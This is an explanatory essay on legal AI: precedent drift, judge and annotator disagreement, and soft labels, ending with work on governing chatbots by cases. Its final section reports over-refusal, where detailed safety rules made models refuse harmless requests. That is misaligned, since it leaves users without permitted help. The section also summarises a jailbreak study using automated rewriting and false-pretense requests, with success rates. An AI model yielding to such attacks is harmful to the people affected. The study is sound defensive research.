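OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, so these scores are probably out of date. The test also left out decisions that limit or discredit a precedent without overruling it. Those are harder to recognize, so a newer model that identifies explicit overrulings might still miss them.

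### Keeping the cases current

The most direct remedy is to date each entry and retire it when a court rejects it, so that the search ignores it. A program can easily retire an entry, but a lawyer has to decide which of its near-copies should go too, and whether the new ruling covers all of them or only those in some industries. Marking an entry as retired is safer than deleting it. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues note that the balance between legal values can swing back like a pendulum, so a later court may revive a consideration that an earlier one set aside.

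Developers can avoid some of this work by giving older cases less weight automatically. One simple rule halves a case's weight after a fixed number of years:

weight = 0.5^(age / half-life)

With a half-life of five years, a 20-year-old case has a weight of 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. If a clause's five nearest neighbors are a new ruling and four opposing cases of that age, the new ruling wins by 1 to 0.25, whereas it would lose an unweighted vote by one to four.

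Age is a poor sign of whether a precedent still holds. If everyone knows that a clause is unfair, companies may stop using it and courts may stop hearing cases about it. The precedents on that clause then grow old because the rule is settled, and a program that discounts old precedents would gradually lose the clearest part of the law.

Results from human-rights cases also suggest that favoring recent cases can make predictions slightly worse. Santosh and colleagues trained a program on one year at a time, in order, so that the newest cases had the last influence on its weights. In repeated tests on the following year, its average micro-F1 was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for ordinary training on all the earlier cases at once. Adding a sample of older cases to each year's training raised the score to 0.70.

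A method with the opposite aim, which penalizes patterns that do not hold in every period, reached 0.76. But its macro-F1 was 0.49, compared with 0.51 for ordinary training, so it probably did worse on rarer articles. Relying on stable patterns makes sense when the caseload changes, but it may work badly on cases where the law has changed.

In a system that retrieves cases for a language model, the developer only has to add the new case and retire the old ones. But the model may still follow what it learned about the old law in its general training. It may also follow near-copies of the old cases that the developer failed to retire, since the model in the Chilean study often followed the majority of the cases it was shown. A developer could check for both problems by reversing a few stored verdicts and counting how many of the model's answers change.

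Somebody still has to notice when a new decision conflicts with old ones. A program can help by comparing each new decision with the most similar earlier ones and alerting a lawyer when the verdicts differ. Horty's result model gives a stricter test, under which two decisions conflict only if the earlier one already required the opposite verdict in the new case. The lawyer then has to work out whether the court changed the law, made a mistake or relied on an unrecorded factor. Since the Polish authority does not issue decisions finding a clause fair, its decisions alone could never trigger this alert.

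A norm's meaning may change gradually without any one decision obviously conflicting with earlier ones. Suppose courts used to find 10% of clauses with notice unfair, and then find four of the next ten unfair. If the rate were still 10%, four or more would be found unfair only about 1.3% of the time, so a lawyer should look at those cases. Predictions made before the judgment, like those of JURI SAYS, are useful for detecting such changes. A run of wrong predictions about one article would be a reason to investigate, although an unusual set of cases could also cause it.

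### When the program influences the norm

All these remedies depend on new decisions that are independent of the program. Some critics would object that a widely used AI system will influence the decisions it later learns from. For example, if officials trust the Polish authority's tool too much, they may confirm wrong flags, which may then become precedents for later flags.

The tool can also hide a change in the law even when nobody trusts it too much. In the example of 100 change clauses, the classifier passes every clause that gives notice. If officials review only flagged clauses, they will make no decisions about clauses that give notice, even after the share of these that is unfair has risen from 10% to 40%. They will still find 90% of the flagged clauses unfair, so the classifier will seem to work as well as before.

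Companies could add to the effect by deleting any clause that a popular checker flags, because this is cheaper than defending it in court. Under Polish law, a term is abusive partly because it is contrary to good practice. If most companies drop a harmless clause because the checker flags it, a court may later see the companies that still use it as departing from good practice. If the court then rules the clause abusive, the checker's mistake will have contributed to that ruling.

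Everyone who applies an open-textured term helps to shape it, including textbook authors and companies' own lawyers, so influence alone is not a good reason to reject the tool. But one program can repeat the same mistake in thousands of contracts, whereas different lawyers make different mistakes. Unlike the program, a court also hears both sides and gives reasons that a higher court can review. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly contract checkers influence companies or officials, so the size of the problem is unclear.

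An authority can limit the problem by recording whether the official saw the program's verdict before deciding, and by training only on decisions made without seeing it. Random checks of clauses the program passed would also help. In the example, a sample of 20 clauses with notice would contain about two unfair ones before the law changed and about eight afterward.

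## When judges disagree, is that noise or information?

Two lawyers can give different verdicts on the same clause on the same day, with no change in the law to explain it. Suppose one lawyer calls the clause "We may change these terms for business reasons" fair and another calls it unfair. There are three possible explanations:

- One of them made a mistake. For example, she overlooked a later sentence that lets customers leave free of charge, and would change her verdict if somebody pointed it out.
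- They have stable differences. One works for a consumer organization and the other advises companies, and they would disagree about similar clauses next week too.
- The norm leaves the case open. No court has decided whether "business reasons" is specific enough, and a careful judge could go either way.

Only mistakes are label noise, and a developer should correct them if possible. Stable differences between judges require the developer to choose whose view the program should follow. When the norm leaves a case open, the program may need to report uncertainty. But datasets rarely record why verdicts conflict, and the causes overlap. For instance, a judge's leanings probably matter most in cases that the norm leaves open.

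### What mistakes do to the data

Imagine 1,000 clauses, of which 100 are unfair, and judges who have a 10% chance of getting any verdict wrong. On average, the record would look like this:

| | Recorded as unfair | Recorded as fair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually unfair | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Actually fair | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The record lists 180 of the 1,000 clauses (18%) as unfair, when only 100 (10%) are. Half of those 180 labels are false because the judges had nine times as many fair clauses as unfair ones to mislabel.

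A perfect classifier would agree with this record on 900 clauses, so its measured accuracy would be 90%, but its measured F1 would be only 0.64. Of the 100 unfair clauses it flagged, 90 would be recorded as unfair, for a precision of 0.90. Those 90 are half of the 180 clauses recorded as unfair, so its measured recall would be 0.50.

Random mistakes do less harm in training than in testing. If judges mislabel 10% of fair and unfair clauses at random, a classifier with enough examples can still learn to separate the two. Systematic mistakes are worse. If every judge wrongly condemns a certain type of clause, more data will not reveal the problem, and a program that copies the mistake will get a perfect score when tested on their labels.

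A developer who knows the error rate can correct the totals. Let p be the true share of unfair clauses, q the recorded share and e the error rate. Then

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With q = 0.18 and e = 0.10, p is 0.08/0.80, or 0.10. The same formula corrects a classifier's measured accuracy if its mistakes are unrelated to the judges'. A measured accuracy of 82%, for example, would mean a true accuracy of 90%. In 2013 Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues showed how to adjust training penalties in a similar way, so that on average they equal the penalties that correct labels would give.

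The recorded verdicts alone are not enough to estimate e. A record with 18% of clauses marked unfair fits a true share of 10% with an error rate of 10% and a true share of about 14% with an error rate of 5% equally well. To estimate e, someone has to recheck a sample of the verdicts, or several judges have to decide the same cases.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for cases with several judges in 1979. They applied it to anesthetists who had assessed the same patients' fitness for a general anesthetic. With contract clauses, it would work like this:

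1. Take the majority verdict on each clause as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each judge's verdicts with that guess, and estimate how often the judge passes unfair clauses and condemns fair ones.
3. Recalculate the probability that each clause is unfair, giving more weight to the judges with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first calls a clause unfair, and the other two call it fair. If half of all clauses are unfair, the odds that this one is unfair are

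(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

That is a probability of 80%, so the method sides with the reliable judge against the majority.

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that every clause has one right verdict and that the judges make their mistakes independently. Neither assumption fits judges who consistently disagree on principle. If two consumer lawyers and one company lawyer disagree in this way, the method will tend to rate the company lawyer as unreliable, and it would tend to rate the consumer lawyer as unreliable if the numbers were reversed.

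Registers rarely contain enough information for either correction, because they hold one verdict per clause. The Polish register includes hundreds of rulings on nearly identical clauses that send disputes to the court for the company's head office, but it lists only rejected clauses, so it would not show whether some judges had upheld one.

### How often decision-makers disagree

American asylum cases provide the best-known evidence on disagreement, because many officials apply the same legal standard to large numbers of similar cases. Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analyzed about 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, and later appeals. Grant rates differed greatly even between officials in the same office who had each decided many claims from the same country. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese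 applicants ranged from zero to 68%. An applicant's chances also depended on the judge's gender and previous jobs.

The differences were still there in more recent data. *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), by TRAC, an American research organization that analyzes government records, covers judges who decided at least 100 asylum cases from fiscal year 2019 to 2024. In San Francisco, one judge denied 1.3% of claims and another 91.6%. In TRAC's figures to August 2025, San Francisco again ranked first for differences between judges in the same court.

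San Francisco has 50 such judges, so these two are extremes. In one Houston court with 23 judges, the gap was 29 points. Comparisons within a court also depend on cases being assigned randomly. The government says they are, but TRAC notes that some judges now have specialized caseloads.

A difference in grant rates shows that two judges disagree, but not always how often. Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out the possible range. If two judges would grant shares p₁ and p₂ of the same cases, the share on which they disagree, d, must satisfy

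|p₁ − p₂| ≤ d ≤ min(p₁ + p₂, 2 − p₁ − p₂)

If the two San Francisco judges had comparable caseloads, they would disagree on 90.3% to 92.9% of cases. Judges with equal grant rates can also disagree often, since two judges who each grant half of all claims could disagree on anywhere from none to all of them. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, studied Canadian refugee cases that a second judge later reviewed, and estimated that judges with the same approval rate disagree on 13% of claimants.

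Fischman distinguishes this inconsistency from indeterminacy, the share of cases in which the law does not require a particular result, and from error, the share in which the judge's decision conflicts with the result the law requires. We can't measure indeterminacy or error separately from records with one judge per case, but we can rule out some combinations of the two.

Whenever the two San Francisco judges disagree, either the law leaves the case open or one of them is wrong. If the law settled every case, their average error rate would be at least 45%, half of 90.3%. If it left 50% of cases open, the average would be at least 20%. If it left more than 90% open, it's possible that neither judge made any errors. The data fit all of these possibilities, so choosing between them requires a view about how much the law settles. Hart thought it leaves some cases open, while his critic Ronald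 Dworkin argued that even hard cases have a right answer.

More agreement would not necessarily mean fewer errors. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94% of asylum claims in June 2026. If two judges decided the same claims and each denied 94%, they could disagree on at most 12% of them, whether or not the denials were correct.

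The many new judges that the Trump administration had appointed accounted for only part of the rise. Of 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters had become stricter, by an average of 33 points. A judge's leanings can therefore change, and a model of how a judge decided in 2021 could be badly wrong about that judge in 2026. Some of this change may reflect new policies or different cases rather than judges changing their minds.

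Lawyers probably disagree less about contract clauses than judges do about asylum claims. Lawyers assessing a clause can at least read the same text, whereas an asylum claim often depends on whether the judge believes the applicant.

### Agreement among contract annotators

For AGB-DE, the German dataset, one expert from each of two consumer organizations first assessed the same small set of clauses. They agreed on 76% of them, according to Braun and Matthes. They disagreed only about how to interpret laws or court rulings, never about what a clause meant. Many disagreements involved vague legal terms, such as "unreasonably long" in the German civil code's ban on overlong payment deadlines. The pattern suggests that few disagreements were careless mistakes.

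Fischman's formula also implies that at least one expert in this trial called 12% or more of the clauses void, because two people can disagree on 24% of clauses only if the shares they call void add up to at least 24%. In the finished dataset, the share was 4.8%. The trial clauses may have been unusually bad, or the experts may have become more cautious after discussing their differences.

The experts then agreed on how to interpret the vague terms and decided that in doubtful cases, such as when courts had ruled differently, they would choose the more consumer-friendly reading. After that, only one person assessed each clause, because hiring more cost too much. The rule should make the labels more consistent, but it also labels doubtful clauses "void" without marking them as doubtful, so a program trained on these labels cannot learn to distinguish a clause that every court would reject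 from one on which courts are divided.

Agreement was much higher in the CLAUDETTE project, whose two experts had a kappa of 0.87. The formula for kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each expert flagged 11% of sentences, they would agree on about 80% by chance, and a kappa of 0.87 would mean they agreed on about 97%. But CLAUDETTE's three grades of fairness come with detailed instructions that treat some types of clause as always potentially unfair. Experts who follow the same instructions can agree closely even if they would disagree about what a court should decide.

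The Chilean dataset has no agreement figure. One expert labeled each contract, the other reviewed the labels, and they settled on the final version together. Löffler and colleagues say they report no kappa because of this review. The review probably caught mistakes, but the second expert had already seen the first one's labels, and the published labels don't show where the two differed.

In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) found that the creators of every legal dataset he analyzed had removed all traces of disagreement between annotators. Many of the publications also gave little information about how the creators got from the original annotations to the final labels. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) reports that Braun examined 29 publications and found an average kappa of 0.76 for pairs of annotators.

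That study also had eight law students mark features such as definitions and obligations in 200 provisions of EU law. Pairs of students agreed well on references to other laws (kappa 0.91) but less well on which terms a provision defined (0.62). The students then learned where they had disagreed, but not what the others had answered, and revised their work. Agreement on the text of exceptions rose from 0.61 to 0.79, while agreement on if-then statements fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.74.

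Asking the same person twice can help identify why judges disagree. A lawyer who gives different verdicts on the same clause a month apart may have made a mistake or found the case close. If two lawyers each repeat their own verdicts but contradict each other, the difference between them is probably stable. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends measuring both kinds of agreement, but finds that language researchers very rarely report how well annotators agree with themselves.

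### Training on the votes

Developers can keep disagreement in the data with soft labels, which record the distribution of opinions. If five of seven judges find a violation, the soft label is 5/7, or about 0.71, whereas an ordinary label would be "violation".

During training, a common penalty for a predicted probability p, given a label y, is

penalty = −y ln(p) − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

For the five-to-two vote, the penalties would be:

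| Predicted probability of a violation | Penalty with ordinary label (y = 1) | Penalty with soft label (y = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The ordinary label rewards the model for being almost certain, while the soft label rewards it for matching the judges' vote.

The European Court of Human Rights is a natural place to test this because it publishes its vote counts. Most of its contested cases go to a Chamber of seven judges, and a few to a Grand Chamber of 17. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected the votes from about 11,000 cases. The judges voted on 17,604 alleged violations of particular articles and split on only about 7% of them. In roughly 60% of the split Chamber votes, a single judge dissented.

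The researchers looked for case features associated with closer votes. Judges were slightly more divided when the accused country was more democratic. They were no more divided in the Grand Chamber, and slightly less divided in cases that the court later selected as especially important. The study also reports more disagreement when the applicant was vulnerable (p = 0.006), but its test statistic of −1.89 normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, so this result is weaker than it seems.

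Xu and colleagues then trained a version of BERT to predict violations and checked two kinds of calibration. A model is calibrated to outcomes if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. It is calibrated to people if its probabilities match the share of judges who voted each way. If five of seven judges find a violation, the share is 0.71, so a prediction of 0.95 is off by 0.24. In the table, lower numbers are better except for F1.

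| Model | F1 on split votes | Calibration error on outcomes, all votes | Distance from judges, unanimous votes | Distance from judges, split votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary labels, confidence reduced | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Soft labels | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Cases that split the judges were also harder for the model. With ordinary labels, its F1 was 0.69 on unanimous votes and 0.54 on split ones. Among the split cases, though, the difficulty of a case for the model had almost no correlation with how divided the judges were.

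Soft labels helped only a little. The model made noticeably fewer overconfident predictions when the judges disagreed, but its average distance from their votes hardly changed. Its F1 on split votes fell, though that drop is uncertain because the test set had only 112 of them. The small benefit is not surprising, since 93% of the votes were unanimous and so kept the same labels. A lone dissent in a Chamber changes a label only from 1 to 0.86. Soft labels might help more with a court or a group of annotators that disagreed more often.

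The second row uses temperature scaling, which makes every prediction less confident by dividing the model's raw scores by the same number. With the study's value of 5.5, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.63. This almost eliminated the calibration error on outcomes. It also brought the model closer to the judges on split votes, but only because the model became unsure about everything, including the cases on which the judges were unanimous. A developer who checked only the usual calibration score would not notice that the model was unsure about the unanimous cases too.

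*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) also found that soft labels did little. It compared nine ways of using earlier cases as training data for predicting Grand Chamber rulings on the right to a fair trial. One method kept the Chamber's verdicts, another averaged its judges' votes, a third counted any vote for a violation as a violation, and a fourth kept only unanimous cases. For one case, the average prediction ranged from 0.02 to 0.93 depending on the method.

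None of these methods worked well. Their scores are correlations, where 1 means perfect prediction and about 0 means guessing. On Chamber cases, training on the original verdicts and training on averaged votes both scored 0.14. On Grand Chamber cases, training on averaged votes scored 0.02 and training on Grand Chamber cases alone scored 0.19, but the test had only 34 such cases and the results varied a lot between runs. The experiment gives some evidence that the treatment of labels matters, but weaker evidence that any one treatment is best.

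*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) similarly found that, for programs that predict whether defendants will appear in court, the treatment of uncertain labels affected the results at least as much as the choice of model. The uncertainty there had a different source, since nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have appeared if released.

### Predicting named groups of judges

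Soft labels show how much annotators disagreed but not who was on which side. *Jury Learning* (Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, 2022), which deals mainly with toxic online comments, proposes a method that keeps both. A model predicts how each annotator would label a comment, using the text, the annotator's earlier labels and details such as age and political views. The user then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the program samples matching annotators, predicts their verdicts and combines them. When content moderators chose their own juries, the juries' verdicts differed from those of an ordinary classifier on 14% of comments.

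For contracts, a user could ask how a panel of six consumer lawyers and six company lawyers would vote. Braun and Matthes acknowledge that their annotators for AGB-DE, who all worked for consumer organizations, might interpret the law more in consumers' favor than a corporation's lawyer would. If both groups labeled the contracts, users could see which flags depend on that difference. A program trained on AGB-DE applies the consumer organizations' view to everyone, and its users may not realize this.

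Someone still has to choose the jury, and a company could choose one that approves its contract. But whoever builds an ordinary dataset makes a similar choice when hiring annotators, and jury learning at least makes that choice visible.

The method also needs many verdicts from each person, which real courts may not provide. Xu and colleagues decided against modeling the ideologies of individual human-rights judges, partly because the judges serve limited terms and sit in changing panels. A 2019 French law prohibits using judges' names to analyze or predict their decisions. The CJEU issues a single judgment without dissents, so there are no individual votes to learn from.

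### Does a close vote make a weaker label?

A lawyer might object that soft labels misrepresent the law. Courts vote to turn disagreement into one decision, and a four-to-three judgment binds the parties as firmly as a unanimous one. A company that loses by one vote must stop using its clause with all its customers. Steging and Zbiegień note that the human-rights court's Chamber rulings are binding unless a higher panel overturns them. Fischman cites a practical argument from the American judge Louis Brandeis, that settling a rule can matter more than settling it correctly because people need to plan around it.

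This is a good argument for recording a decided clause as "unfair", however close the vote was. It also applies to clauses that a precedent settles. If a new clause has the same factors as the old one, a later court can't use the earlier dissent as a reason to ignore the ruling.

The argument is weaker for clauses that no precedent settles. A close vote to strike down a clause suggests that a slightly better one might have been upheld, and that a different panel might have upheld the same clause. A program that ranks new clauses by risk can use that information and still treat the old verdict as binding.

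A developer who trains a model on vote splits would have to use them carefully, because the share of judges who favor a verdict differs from the probability that the panel reaches it. If each of seven judges independently had a 5/7 (71%) chance of voting "unfair", a majority would vote that way about 89% of the time. A company that wants to know whether it will lose needs the 89%, while a researcher who studies disagreement needs the 71%. A developer who stores both the verdict and the vote can train for either purpose.

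The appeal to authority does not apply to most labels in the unfair-terms datasets, because they come from annotators, who lack a court's legal power to settle a question by majority. When two of three annotators agree and dataset creators delete the third's opinion, they lose information without making the label more authoritative.

A binding verdict does not settle the reasons behind it either. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), experts in human-rights law marked the facts they thought supported a case's outcome, and they agreed only weakly. A program trained on one expert's reasons may therefore learn that expert's view of the case, even when nobody disputes the verdict.

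### Describing a clause and judging it

Some disagreement comes from the question annotators answer. A developer might ask whether a clause requires notice or lets customers leave, then apply a rule to the answers, which seems more objective than asking whether the clause is unfair. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that the two methods can produce different verdicts.

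The researchers invented four simple codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They recruited online workers and split them into two groups. One group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker found any of the three. The other group read the code and said whether the item violated it, then marked the features that justified their answer. For each code, 20 people from each group labeled each of 2,000 items.

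The descriptions produced more violations in all four settings. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The groups differed significantly on 38% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals that the describers found contentious. If people judged violations by checking for the features, the two groups should have given about the same verdicts.

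Combining three answers could explain part of this difference. If people have a 10% chance of wrongly seeing each of three absent features, they will see at least one of them 27% of the time. But the workers who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so this can't be the whole explanation. Telling the describers about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation.

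The difference also appeared in models trained on the two kinds of label. When tested against people's direct judgments of violations, models trained on descriptions were less accurate and produced more false positives. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from adding 20% to 40% label noise, or from removing 50% to 95% of the training data. For online comments, training on direct judgments instead improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model.

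These errors mostly go in one direction, so collecting more descriptions would not cancel them out as it would random noise. The Dawid-Skene method would not help either if all the annotators answered the descriptive question, because it would only find the most reliable descriptions. A developer needs at least a test set of direct judgments to detect the problem.

Some CLAUDETTE labels, such as the automatic grade for "contract by using" clauses, are close to descriptions. If judges give companies the benefit of the doubt, a program trained on such labels will flag more clauses than courts would reject. That may be acceptable in a tool that searches for suspicious clauses, but not in one that predicts verdicts.

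The experiment used invented codes and untrained workers, so the effect could differ in size or even direction for lawyers. EU law requires courts to resolve doubts about a term's meaning in the consumer's favor, and the AGB-DE annotators had a similar rule for when the law was unclear. Consumer lawyers might therefore find more violations when they judge a clause than when they describe it.

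## Have decided cases been used to govern what AI systems do?

Researchers have used decided cases mainly to judge text that people wrote. In one experiment, people and a language model matched Reddit moderators' verdicts more accurately with past decisions than with written rules in most of the communities tested. Few experiments have tested whether cases change a model's own answers. In the main one, the cases came from the researchers or from language models, not from a court or other authority.

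### Training from written principles

A company can tell its chatbot not to be unfair, but somebody still has to decide what is unfair in a particular conversation. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model makes most of those decisions. The developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. One principle asks for the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the training, which works roughly like this:

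1. Developers train a model to follow instructions, even harmful ones, and give it a range of harmful requests.
2. A copy of the model criticizes each answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises the answer. They repeat this several times, with a new principle each time.
3. The developers train a new model on the revised answers, along with some ordinary helpful ones.
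4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one in each pair that better follows a randomly chosen principle.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the new model more likely to give the kind of answer that the judge prefers.

People write the principles, but a model interprets them in steps 2 and 4. According to Caputo's 2025 law-review article *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Anthropic's first constitution drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic later asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, and ended up with 75. Public votes can make a constitution more representative, but they don't provide guidance on how to apply it.

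OpenAI uses a related method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes training on such rules as the current paradigm for reasoning models.

Developers can show the judge model decided cases alongside the principle, train a model on the cases directly, or retrieve relevant cases and add them to the prompt when the model answers. Some already use examples in a limited way. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, illustrates many rules with sample requests and better and worse replies. OpenAI writes these examples itself, so they are closer to textbook illustrations than to decided cases.

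### How differently models read the same rule

He and colleagues measured how much room such principles leave for interpretation. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into rules, such as one requiring a response to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google then judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

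For 20 of the 56 rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, they were not unanimous in more than 85% of conversations. One of the two required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". For comparison, five coin flips give a mix of heads and tails 94% of the time.

The measure is strict, because a single dissenter counts as disagreement. If each model independently departed from a shared answer only 13% of the time, the five would still fail to agree in about half of the conversations. To measure how evenly the models split, He and colleagues used entropy:

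D = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of models that gave each verdict. D is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

Some of the disagreement was probably about whether a rule applied at all. The conversations were a random sample of ordinary chats, and it is unclear how a reply about a spreadsheet could indicate a desire for humanity's benefit. A court usually decides first whether a rule covers the case, but Constitutional AI has no separate step for this.

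He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. In the first, they told the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or in light of its purpose. In the second, they rewrote a rule repeatedly until a model reached similar verdicts under 12 different methods of interpretation. Both remedies made the verdicts more consistent, although the first worked better for some rules than for others. More consistent verdicts are not necessarily better, since five models would also agree if they all read a rule too narrowly. The researchers also describe how precedent limits judges' discretion, but neither remedy used precedents.

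### A repository of cases for chatbots

The best-known proposal for giving chatbots precedents is *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The team set out to collect questions that people might ask an AI system, together with judgments about which kinds of answer are appropriate. OpenAI funded the work. The team started with legal advice, where a chatbot can do harm either by answering badly or by refusing to help.

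The 33 seed cases came from a Reddit forum for legal questions and from case studies. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and shows ads asks what legal strategy to adopt. In another, someone wants to remove a guest who has overstayed, owes money and has become violent.

In August 2023 the team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly American and British lawyers. The experts compared five types of response: a warning that the question violates the content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They then discussed which features of the case affected their choice. For the game company, these included where it operated, whether it had underage users, and whether its advertisers also collected data. The team calls these features dimensions, and they serve much the same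 purpose as the dimensions in HYPO.

GPT-4 then varied the seed cases along these dimensions. For example, it wrote one version in which the advertisers collected no data, one in which they collected data but kept it to themselves, and one in which they shared it with the company. The last step was to have members of the public rate each type of response for appropriateness and possible harm, and correct any variations that made no sense.

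The published results cover only the earlier steps, showing that experts could name relevant dimensions and that GPT-4 could write plausible variations. The University of Washington team promises results from a pilot study of the public ratings on the project's website but does not give any there. Caputo wrote in his 2025 article that nobody had yet used the repository to train a model. He has since begun working with the team.

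A full repository would also require a lot of rating. If each of the 33 seed cases had five dimensions with three possible values each, it would have 3⁵ = 243 versions, for a total of about 8,000 cases. With five types of response to each case, people would have to rate about 40,000 responses. The team would have to choose which combinations to include, and that choice would affect what a model could learn.

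### Deciding by precedent on Reddit

Two members of the same team tested precedents on a task where communities had already made many decisions. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, describe a method with three steps:

1. The program uses embeddings to find the 15 past cases most similar to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each of them as a precedent or as not applicable.
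3. The new case gets the most common verdict among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, the closest case decides.

Suppose a Reddit comment invites people to join a chat server for a game. If the reviewer selects four earlier comments as precedents, and moderators removed three of them, the program removes the new one. The reviewer decides only which cases are relevant, so this is nearest-neighbor voting with a filter. The precedents are binding in the sense that nobody can overrule the vote.

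In one task, participants or GPT-4 Turbo decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and Chen and Zhang compared these decisions with the moderators' decisions. In the other, participants or the model rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the average rating given by people with similar experience of online abuse. The human-led version had 35 Reddit users and 60 paid online workers. A comparison group received written rules instead of cases. These were the community's guidelines for the first task and the original raters' instructions for the second.

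The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the verdicts were with precedents than with rules.

| Community or group | People deciding | GPT-4 Turbo deciding |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |
| Had seen toxic posts but not been a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |

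People judged only 10 comments from r/Coronavirus and 20 from r/Games, so the human results for those groups rest on very few cases. On a larger set, which only GPT-4 Turbo judged, precedents were significantly better for every group. The gain was 30.0 points for r/Games, 13.3 for r/AmItheAsshole and 9.2 for r/Coronavirus.

The rules were also at a disadvantage because moderators often apply criteria that their guidelines do not mention, and past decisions can reveal these. In the toxicity task, every group received the same rules, although the correct answers differed from group to group. Only past ratings could show that a group tends to give a certain kind of insult a 4. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cases help to predict a particular group's decisions, but weaker evidence that they explain a shared concept such as toxicity better than a well-written rule would.

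Deciding cases by the precedents' vote seems to have mattered more than letting people read the precedents. After selecting precedents, the human participants also gave their own verdict, which could differ from the vote. In four of the five groups, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people who had only the rules. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, a forum about personal conflicts, where they were 20 points more accurate. Chen and Zhang suggest that the forum's comments contain so much detail that even a relevant precedent can point to the wrong verdict.

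This is a reason not to expect too much from worked examples in a rulebook, because a model given them is still free to reach its own verdict. Chen and Zhang did not test free verdicts with GPT-4 Turbo because 15 cases did not fit in one prompt. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so the test would now be easy to run.

### From judging comments to answering requests

A program that removes the right comments has learned to judge other people's text. That ability doesn't ensure that a chatbot will behave well, because a model can correctly label a message as manipulative and still write one. The Chilean system that shows retrieved clauses to a language model and the altered criminal cases in *PROSE* also concern judgments about text.

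*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) compared a long list of safety rules with a short, general rule accompanied by illustrative cases, and measured models' own answers. In its example, a teacher asks for help with a cybersecurity assignment in which students attack a simple website that they host themselves. A rule against helping with any cyberattack would forbid this, but a model that had seen cases about context might correctly classify the request as harmless.

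The researchers first put the rules or cases in the prompts of three open models. They then sent the models harmful requests disguised in two ways. In one attack, they had another model rewrite a request repeatedly until it worked, and in the other, they made the request under false pretenses. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, so lower numbers are better.

| Model and attack | No safety prompt | Detailed rules | Short rule and cases |
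|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, rewriting | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B, false pretenses | 19% | 62% | 56% |
| Llama 3 70B, rewriting | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B, false pretenses | 39% | 51% | 39% |
| Deepthought 8B, rewriting | 84% | 56% | 48% |
| Deepthought 8B, false pretenses | 49% | 27% | 20% |

The short rule with cases did better than the detailed rules every time. But the Llama models were usually safest with no safety prompt. Only Deepthought, which writes out its reasoning before answering, clearly benefited from either prompt. Jin and colleagues suggest that long rules make a model focus on the listed dangers and miss others. The detailed rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests, possibly because words such as "eliminate" in a question about cutting jobs looked dangerous.

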